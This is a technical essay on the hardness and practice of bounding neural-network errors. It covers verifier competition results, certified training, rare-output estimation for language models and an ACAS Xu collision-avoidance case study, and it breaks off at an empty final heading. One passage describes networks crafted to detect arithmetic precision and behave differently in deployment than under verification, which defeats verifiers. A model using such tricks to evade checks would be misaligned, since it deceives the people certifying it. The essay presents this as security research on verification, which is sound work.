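Sampling estimates the average error quickly, but calculating it exactly is a counting problem. Let g be the output of the 3-SAT network, and suppose one more unit computes ReLU(3g − (m − 1)). For true/false inputs, this unit outputs 1 if they satisfy all m clauses and 0 otherwise. If the target is 0 and each input is a fair coin toss, the average error is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Multiplying this fraction by 2^n, where n is the number of variables, gives the number of satisfying assignments.

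Counting solutions of this kind is complete for *#P*, the class of problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check. #P-complete problems are at least as hard as those in NP, since counting the solutions also determines whether any exist. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* extends the result to narrow networks by proving that counting the zeros of a ReLU network on a special set of encoded inputs is #P-complete at width 3.

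With uniform inputs from the unit cube, computing the exact average error against the target 0 is #P-hard even for a single ReLU unit. The worst-case error is easy to find, because each input can be set separately to whichever end of its range raises the output. As b increases, the average error of the unit ReLU(b − a₁x₁ − … − a_dx_d) grows at a rate equal to the volume of the part of the cube where the unit is on. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that calculating this volume exactly is #P-hard. The volume can be calculated from the exact averages at a few nearby values of b, so computing those averages must be #P-hard too.

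Sampling is enough for a user who needs to know the average error only to within 0.01. The hardness matters when a tiny average has to be distinguished from zero, which for the network above means solving 3-SAT. If a formula with 100 variables has a single solution, the network's average error is 2^−100, or about 10^−30, and no realistic sample will contain the one bad input.

### Robust learning

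Training can also fail for lack of computing time, even when the data are sufficient. Berner and colleagues describe a result by Sitan Chen and others showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn ReLU networks of constant depth to a small mean squared error, although a moderate number of samples contains enough information to do so.

Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn found a similar gap for *robust* classifiers, which must still label an input correctly after an attacker moves it a short distance. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2018), they proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one, given unlimited computing time.

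They then constructed a task where computing time is the obstacle. An efficient algorithm can learn a simple linear rule that classifies ordinary inputs well, but small perturbations cause it to make errors. Another classifier withstands large perturbations, and a modest number of examples is enough to determine it. But no efficient algorithm of a certain type can find a classifier that withstands even small perturbations.

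These are *statistical query* algorithms, which learn from approximate averages over the data, without access to individual examples. Many standard methods work this way or nearly so, though Berner and colleagues caution that gradient-based training does not always fit the definition. Bubeck and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may be an unavoidable result of limited computing power. They prove this for one artificial task, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs resembles that task.

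## Experiments that bound the error of trained networks

The hardness theorems do not determine how long it takes to certify the networks that people train in practice. An annual competition has measured this for worst-case properties since 2020. Research on average behaviour is newer and covers much smaller networks.

### Bound propagation and branching on two units

Most successful verifiers combine two techniques. *Bound propagation* computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, and *branch and bound* splits a problem into cases when the ranges are too wide. A gentler version of the ramp is enough to show both. Let

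g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for inputs from −1 to 2. The output is 0 up to x = 0, climbs to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 1.1.

With plain intervals, the first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 2. The proof fails because, as with the ramp, the intervals don't reflect that both units have the same input.

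Linear bound propagation keeps track of x by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line for the first unit is 2(x + 1)/3. With α = 2/3, the lower line for the second is 2(x − 1)/3. Therefore

g(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − 2(x − 1)/3 = 4/3.

The choice of α matters because α = 0 or α = 1 would give an upper bound of 2, no better than the interval bound. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good values of α by gradient ascent.

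Because 4/3 is still above 1.1, the verifier branches on whether the first unit is on or off. If the unit is off, x is at most 0 and both units output 0. If the unit is on, it outputs x, and the second unit's lower line with α = 1 gives g(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. The output is below 1.1 in both cases, which proves the property.

| Method | Proven range of g |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 |
| Lines | −1/3 to 4/3 |
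| Lines, after one split | 0 to 1 (exact) |

This split doesn't improve the interval bounds, which are still −1 to 2 for x between 0 and 2. Each split can double the number of cases, so the worst-case running time is exponential, as expected for an NP-complete problem. Tight lines help because they settle many cases without further splits.

### The 2026 verification competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026, the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on these instances using rented cloud machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, vibecheck,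 solved 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

One entrant submitted SuperSimple to test how well simple methods perform. It searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries to prove the property using linear bounds without branching. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter as many as the winner.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. Time limits are averages per instance.

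| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
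| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone does not determine how hard its properties are to prove. The tool proved every property of VGG16, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel. It proved fewer than two thirds of the properties of transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The percentages also depend on which instances a benchmark includes. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out every image that simple linear bounds could certify, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher.

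The certified regions are often tiny. In one benchmark, a camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree, and in 93 of 100 cases the best tools proved that the label stays the same.

One benchmark encodes 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks, much like the construction that proves NP-completeness. Four tools solved all 100 instances within time limits that averaged 100 seconds per instance. Exponential worst-case time therefore did not prevent these tools from solving formulas of this size, although they could still fail on larger ones.

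### Wrong answers from verifiers

In the main track, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave 1, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, an unfinished tool with a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, gave 955.

The α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these counterexamples, vibecheck found 39, and SuperSimple's attack found none. These results are strong evidence against treating a failed attack as a certificate.

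On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT's results may be correct, but the benchmark's creators had removed images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. As a remedy, Ladner and colleagues set the long-term goal of requiring every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

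### When a certificate bounds the error

Most of these certificates concern stability around a given input. Like the constancy test described earlier, they bound the error against the target only where the input's correct label is known and is known to hold throughout the region.

Some benchmarks compare a network with a known reference. In a *learned index*, a network predicts where a database stores a record. The correct location is known from the database, and the property requires the prediction to stay within a given range for every key in an interval. The benchmark that contains these networks also covers two other uses of networks in computer systems, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 of its properties. The networks have between 33,000 and 37 million parameters, and the average time limit was just under two minutes.

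Another benchmark compares a network that steers a taxiing aircraft with a linear model on each of several regions. The property has the form

Ax + b − u ≤ g(x) ≤ Ax + b + u,

simplified here to a single margin u, which is exactly a worst-case error bound. Nine tools solved all 60 instances, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, which makes splitting the input region practical.

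A certificate can also be useful when the target takes too much computation to evaluate. In a benchmark from power engineering, networks predict how to run an electricity grid at the lowest cost. The properties to be verified limit how far a prediction may violate physical and operating constraints, such as the capacity of a line. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 instances. A proof of such a property shows that the predicted plan is nearly feasible, but it doesn't show that the plan's operating cost is low.

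Sometimes the reference is itself an approximation. One benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a drone stable, but it models the drone with a small network trained to imitate its physics. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 80 instances. Applying the proofs to a real drone would require a separate bound on the error of the network that models it.

### Certified accuracy on images

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within a given limit alters the label. The usual limit, ε, caps the change to each pixel value. An ε of 2/255 allows each value to move by up to two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

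Networks trained in the usual way do poorly by this measure, even on images where attacks fail. Researchers therefore use *certified training*, which rewards networks that are easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with a leading method, MTL-IBP, which combines the loss on attacked images with an upper bound on the loss from interval arithmetic. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

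| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

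Progress has been slow. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) gave the record certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, also for 2/255, as 60.5%, when ordinary training already exceeded 95% accuracy. The best network in the table improves on that record by 5.5 points, and its ordinary accuracy is still more than ten points below what ordinary training achieves.

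The timeouts make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network is correct and stable on between 66.0% and 72.6% of the test images, depending on how the unsolved cases turn out. For the wide network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%, so it could be the better of the two. The six networks had 2,994 timeouts in total, which at 1,000 seconds each add up to about 35 days of computing.

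### The limits of interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic is popular in certified training because it is fast, but it has limits that no amount of training can remove. Take the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line, with labels −1, 1 and −1, and suppose that each label holds up to the midpoints −1 and 1. The network

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

has the right sign everywhere between those midpoints and beyond them. For inputs from −0.9 to 0.9, its true outputs lie between 0.1 and 1. Interval arithmetic lets both units reach 0.9 at once and gives −0.8 to 1, so it cannot prove that the output is positive.

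Mirman and colleagues proved that for three such points, every ReLU network of any shape fails the interval test on some interval strictly inside one of the regions. The test is hard to pass partly because a continuous output must be 0 at a midpoint where the label changes. On an interval that almost reaches the midpoint, some outputs are close to 0, so even a slightly loose bound has the wrong sign.

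Interval arithmetic can fail to certify networks with one hidden layer even when there are gaps between the regions. Suppose points with alternating labels are spaced two apart, and a certificate must cover a distance r ≤ 1 on each side of every point. Mirman and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic cannot certify any one-layer network on ⌈2/r⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine points for r = 0.5. Some one-layer network does classify all these regions correctly, so the limit comes from the method of proof.

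They argue that these theorems explain the low certified accuracies. The evidence for this is weak, because their result for networks of any depth needs regions that touch. In 2020, Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved that for any continuous target, some network has interval bounds as close as desired to the target's true range. If there are gaps between the classes, a continuous target can assign the right labels, and intervals can certify some deep enough network. Changes of 2/255 are far smaller than the usual differences between a picture of a cat and one of a truck, which suggests that CIFAR-10 has such gaps. Kaulen's certificates also come from α,β-CROWN, which uses intervals only as a starting point, if at all. The theorems show that intervals can fail on very simple data, but they do not explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 66% and not 90%.

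### Certificates and rounding errors

In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited the difference between the real-number arithmetic assumed in proofs about networks and the rounded arithmetic used by the programs that run them. They took a trained image classifier that a verifier had declared robust, searched for images near the edge of what the verifier accepted, and found some that the running program misclassified. They also built networks that made another verifier give wrong results.

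Szász and colleagues later built networks that can behave differently in deployment than in verification, because they detect the precision or order of the arithmetic operations and change their behaviour accordingly. For example, a sum whose result depends on the precision, like the one in the first section, can switch on a hidden part of the network. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this attack. They also argue that guarantees for the deployed program require much more computation, because the order of operations can vary from run to run.

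These attacks matter most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier. If nobody designed the network to exploit rounding, its rounding errors are usually tiny, and a certificate with a margin larger than those errors still holds. Certificates close to the threshold are less reliable.

The competition has had the same problem. Its earlier rules allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output meets its conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still earns points, but the organisers don't penalise other tools for proving the property.

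Rounding can also help. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that some floating-point network exactly reproduces any target function rounded to floating-point numbers. Interval arithmetic on that network gives bounds close to the target's true range. If an ideal robust classifier exists on floating-point numbers, there is also a network that makes the same predictions and can be certified with interval arithmetic. This is consistent with the theorem about three points because floating-point numbers have gaps between them.

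The result holds even for networks without nonlinear units. Such a network is affine on real numbers, but on a computer every addition and multiplication rounds its result, and rounding is nonlinear. This is an existence theorem, so it doesn't establish whether training will find such a network or how large the network has to be.

### Proving average accuracy from the weights

Researchers have also proved bounds on average accuracy by working out how a network operates. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention layer, which decides how much weight to give each input. The correct output is always known and there are only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. The average accuracy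 was 99.92%.

They then looked for shorter proofs. They examined the network's weights and found that it gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight, before normalization, by about 3.4. For the inputs 62, 62, 62 and 63, the normalized weight on 63 is 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%.

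The first shortcut checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assumes the worst about their order. If the network is right on every such sequence that keeps a longer list's largest and last numbers and takes any other number from that list, it is right on the list too. More aggressive shortcuts also simplify the weights and assume the worst about whatever the simplification leaves out.

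| Proof | Proven accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) |
| At most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
| With simplified weights | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |

The first shortcut takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to check every input and loses fewer than five percentage points. These results are proofs, so they hold with certainty rather than at a statistical confidence level. If some uncertainty is acceptable, sampling is still hard to improve on, because 38,005 random inputs would be enough to estimate the accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence.

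Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that they could not explain. Small unexplained effects in different parts of a network may cancel out in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they all push towards a wrong answer, and their total can quickly become large enough to make the bound useless. Some strategies guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Unexplained effects are a serious problem for larger networks, since a language model has many layers and its builders understand far less of it.

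*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as useful mainly for testing explanations. An explanation that matches the network should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof than one that merely sounds plausible.

### Estimating rare outputs

If a failure occurs once in a hundred million inputs, random testing will probably miss it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether a better method could estimate such probabilities. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. For each model and input type, they chose 256 words or word fragments (*tokens*) that the model outputs with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs per model and input type, then limited each estimation method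 to 65,536 runs.

*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling it more often and weighting the samples to correct for this. Suppose a token appears exactly when the input contains a trigger, which happens in one input out of 100 million. If we generate inputs that contain the trigger half of the time, each hit gets a weight of 10⁻⁸/0.5 = 2 · 10⁻⁸. Half of the inputs are hits, so the average is 10⁻⁸, the token's true probability. The method depends on finding the triggers, and if the search finds none, the estimate is zero.

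The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, needs no examples of the rare output. One version records the network's internal values just before the output, splits each record into two parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent. The 65,536 records then give over four billion combinations, enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹. The estimate is biased if the parts are not independent.

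Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. The scoring rule penalised a tenfold underestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, and would have given an estimate of zero an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. Fitting the curve requires the true probabilities.

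Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has those probabilities in real use. They scored the unadjusted estimates with a rule that gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty. Importance sampling now did poorly because it often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation tended to give estimates that were too high.

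They also tested a method that reaches a rare event in stages. A probability of 10⁻⁹, for example, can be split into nine stages with a probability of 1/10 each. At each stage, the algorithm keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the token, copies them and varies the copies at random. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it was the best method for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation did best because its errors were mostly overestimates.

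None of these estimates is a bound. The staged method, for instance, draws variations from a distribution fitted to the network's internal states. When the fit is poor, as it was for some tokens with hexadecimal inputs, the method can seriously underestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu traced these errors to the poor fit rather than to insufficient computing time.

### Estimating an average without samples

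*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that calculates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. If the input of a ReLU unit has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the unit's average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. In a wide network, each unit of the next layer adds up many such outputs, and the sum is again close to normal, so the calculation can continue layer by layer. To improve accuracy, the algorithm also tracks how the units vary together and how far their distribution is from normal.

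The method was tested on networks with random weights and 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

The algorithm was particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with that budget would almost always have found no such events.

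These tests used untrained networks with random weights. Training creates dependencies between weights that the calculation does not account for. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less accurate once training has changed the weights, and they consider trained networks a key open problem.

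### From specified inputs to real ones

These experiments all rely on an exactly specified set or distribution of inputs, such as a box around an image, four uniformly random numbers, or a prompt with independent tokens. The tokens in real prompts depend on one another, so a probability of 10⁻⁸ in Wu and Hilton's setting is a poor guide to how often a model would produce the same output for its users.

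Certified accuracy is easier to extend to new images because the test images are a sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a share measured on 10,000 images is within 1.4 percentage points of the true share with 95% confidence. The best CIFAR-10 network in the table should be correct and stable on at least 64.6% of new images from the same source, provided nobody used the test images to choose it. This bound combines a worst-case guarantee for the area around each image with an average-case guarantee over images.

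It still does not provide an exit flag, because the network mislabels 16.5% of the test images and some of those wrong labels may also be stable.

Researchers could compare the methods on rare outputs only because they knew the true probabilities from billions of runs. An estimator that works at a probability of 10⁻⁹ could fail at 10⁻¹⁵, where the same check would take about a million times as many runs.

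## Case study: networks that replace an aircraft collision-avoidance table

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, selects its instructions from a numerical table. Engineers trained small networks to replace the table, so anyone who has both can find errors by comparing them entry by entry. Errors are hard to find in most other networks because nobody can list the target's values. Researchers have since tried all three forms of guarantee on the ACAS Xu networks.

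### The table and the networks

The system issues one of five advisories each second: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The advisory depends on seven numbers. Five describe the encounter seen from above: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The table stores a score for every advisory at each of 120 million combinations of these numbers, and the system issues the advisory with the best score.

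Even after its designers thinned it out by a factor of 180, the collision-avoidance table holds 600 million scores and takes up more than 2 GB. Older certified flight computers need a representation smaller than about 120 MB. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) describe a 2.4 MB network with about 600,000 parameters. Running it took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Only one of these networks runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

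A network trained with ordinary squared error could closely match the table's scores and still choose a different advisory. If the table gives a weak left turn a score of 10.0 and a weak right turn 9.9, where higher is better, a network that outputs 9.9 and 10.0 has tiny errors but sends the aircraft the other way. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which adds a penalty for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating any of the others. The penalty factor is four times as large for the best advisory, because each state has one best advisory and four others. With this loss, the network kept 90–94% of the table's turning advisories, compared with 72–74% with squared error.

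### At the entries and between them

A computer can check how closthe network matches the table's entries by running it on all 120 million states and counting the disagreements. The single large network gave a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of states, or about 2.4 million. Its scores had a root mean squared error of 0.923, while the best linear formula had an error of 17.9, roughly the standard deviation of the table's scores.

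A real aircraft is almost never exactly at one of these states, so the system uses the nearest one. The table therefore acts as a step function, with scores that are constant in a small cell around each entry and jump at the cell's edges. The network's scores are continuous, so they cannot match these jumps. For example, the table penalises "clear of conflict" during an alert if the aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. At long range, the score drops from about 0 to −15 or lower at the edge of that region. Any continuous approximator must be off by at least about 7.5, half the jump, near the edge, just as the ramp is off by 1/2 at the step. Julian and colleagues avoided this by removing the penalty from the training data and adding it to the network's output with a formula.

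The advisory itself can jump, because it depends on which score is highest. But to match the table everywhere, the network would have to switch advisories exactly at the cell edges, and it isn't clear that it should, because the edges result from the spacing of the grid. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (Perotto, 2024) lists the forced match between continuous observations and an artificial grid as a drawback of the system, and Julian and colleagues believe that their network interpolates better than the nearest-entry rule. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* warns that a wrong interpolation scheme can result in collisions. The target is therefore fully known only at the table's entries, and someone has to define it between them before a worst-case error has any meaning.

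### Average performance in simulation

In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the large network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table it was trained to approximate. The small networks were at first worse than an updated table, with a probability of 1.85 in 10,000 compared with 1.47. After two changes to the training data, they reached 1.45, practically the same as the updated table.

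A network can match the table's best advisory in most states but rank the other advisories differently. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, the best advisory differed in 2.07% of states, the order of the best two in 23.83%, and the order of all five in 37.94%. The lower ranks can affect the outcome because the system averages scores over several possible positions when sensor readings are uncertain, and combines scores when there are several intruders.

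### Proofs over input regions

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues used the 45 small networks to test a new verifier that splits ReLU units into cases only when necessary. They checked ten properties, each for a stated region of inputs.

| Situation | Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 h |
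| 2. Same as 1 | "Clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 h |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 h |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 h |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 h |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 h |
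| 7. Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left | "Clear" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 h |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 h |
| 10. Distant intruder after a strong left | "Clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 h |

(In these networks the lowest score is the best. The times leave out the runs that timed out.)

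The regions vary greatly in size. Property 3 covers only high speeds, distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, and intruders within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. This region is about one part in 40 million of each network's input range by volume. Property 7 covers the whole input range of one network, and the verifier couldn't determine whether it holds.

Katz and colleagues accepted the 35 violations of property 2 rather than treating them as faults, because the networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory. The violation of property 8 was a real error in which the network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

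None of the ten properties directly bounds the distance between a network and the table. If the table has the same advisory throughout a region, a proof like that of property 5 shows that the network reproduces the advisory there. Other proofs, such as that of property 3, only rule out one wrong answer. Rounding errors could also invalidate the proofs, since the verifier used floating-point arithmetic, which its developers acknowledge does not guarantee soundness. *Reluplex* has nevertheless remained influential. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to convolutional networks, cites the original method's success on ACAS Xu as a sign of its potential.

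### Encounters in a closed loop

Properties of single outputs do not establish that two aircraft will stay apart, because each advisory changes the situation in which the network gives the next one. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

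They worked backwards from the unsafe states, which they divided into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads there. They repeated this until no earlier states were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range and where an encounter begins. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the state of the aircraft before running the network. An unsafe path might exist only because of this rounding, so they replayed each candidate path on the original system.

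The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that was unsafe both with and without rounding. In one such encounter, the drone was flying at 114 feet per second and had already cleared the path of an intruder coming from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The network issued a right-turn command, and 54 seconds later the aircraft were 254 feet apart, a near collision that would not have happened without the system.

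Another case, with a much slower intruder, became unsafe after the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, just as the measured direction to the intruder went from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

They also ran random simulations under the same favourable assumptions, in 100 batches of 1.5 million for each type of encounter:

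| | Aircraft at the same altitude | Vertical separation shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe encounters per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Approximate rate | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| Fastest drone in an unsafe simulation | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest drone in an unsafe case from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Most of the unsafe simulations involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran limited the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved in about 32 minutes that the rounded system was safe. The proof doesn't cover the original, unrounded networks, and it checks for collisions only once a second.

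An earlier study proved a simplified system safe for one fixed pair of speeds, using 227 hours of processor time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced a general method that reuses results from control theory to prove that network controllers stay safe for an unlimited time.

### What the average error concealed

The 2.02% disagreement rate weights every table entry equally, and most entries are easy. Damour and colleagues report in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* that about 95% of advisories at distances above 10,000 feet are "clear of conflict". A program that always gave this advisory would be useless, yet it would agree with the table in about 95% of those states. Below 5,000 feet, only 15% of advisories are "clear of conflict". The large network also did worse on turning advisories,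 changing 6–10% of them.

An encounter also consists of many decisions. The near collision from behind involved about 60 decisions, so a disagreement rate of 2.02% implies about 1.2 expected disagreements. Nearly all encounters end safely, so most disagreements must be harmless, but the average rate does not distinguish them from the dangerous ones. Testing whole encounters is more informative, but a batch of 1.5 million random encounters has a 93% chance of missing the failures that occur once in 21 million. A 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure requires about 64 million.

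A system that lowers the collision rate can still cause collisions. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure compares the number of near collisions with and without the system, so a system can do well even if it creates some that would not otherwise have happened.

The closed-loop analysis did not separate the networks' approximation error from faults in the table or in the system's design, so not every unsafe encounter can be attributed to approximation error. In one unsafe case, the network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get away. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which a more accurate copy of the table would not do. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) identifies when the advice of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS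 Xu, is provably safe, and reports cases in which the real system conflicted with the paper's safety theorem. Even exact emulation of the table would therefore not prove that the aircraft stay apart.

### Falling back on the table

To guarantee agreement with the table, Damour and colleagues divided the input space into boxes whose corners are table entries. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it is one the table also gives there. In flight, a short program finds the box that contains the current input. If that box passed, the network chooses the advisory. Otherwise, the system uses a stored extract of the table.

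This method uses a described error set. The check is sound if the verifiers are, but it raises false alarms because one bad point sends a whole box to the table. It also avoids the problem at the jumps by letting the network give any of the table's advisories for a box. In 87% of the boxes the table has only one advisory, so the network must match it exactly. But the boxes with several advisories are the ones where the system decides whether and how to turn, and there the network can still differ from the nearest table entry.

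The analysis covered aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which gave 304,000 boxes. A fast bound-propagation tool took about 15 minutes per set of networks, and slower verifiers then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it left unresolved. Each failed box takes 24 bytes to store, so the 974 kB list of failed boxes for the networks from the *Reluplex* study implies that about 13% of the boxes failed. For two new sets of networks, the list takes up only about 4 kB, or roughly 0.06% of the boxes. The researchers had trained these networks on the entire table and encouraged overfitting, which is normally a mistake but makes sense when the training data contain every case that matters.

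Five of the new networks, enough for level flight, need about 0.3 MB, whereas Damour and colleagues put the full tables at 4 GB. The comparison flatters the networks, because it covers only one pair of speeds. With the full range of speeds there are about 36.8 million boxes, and each takes 40 bytes. At the same failure rates, the list would grow to about 0.8 MB for the new networks and 200 MB for the older ones. The first would fit on an older flight computer, and the second would not. (The table's scores for the failed boxes would take up additional space.)

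The fallback makes the system about as safe as the table, so the system also has the table's faults. This can still help with certification, because the authorities already recognise the standardised table and the developers only have to justify the replacement.

### Certification in 2025 and 2026

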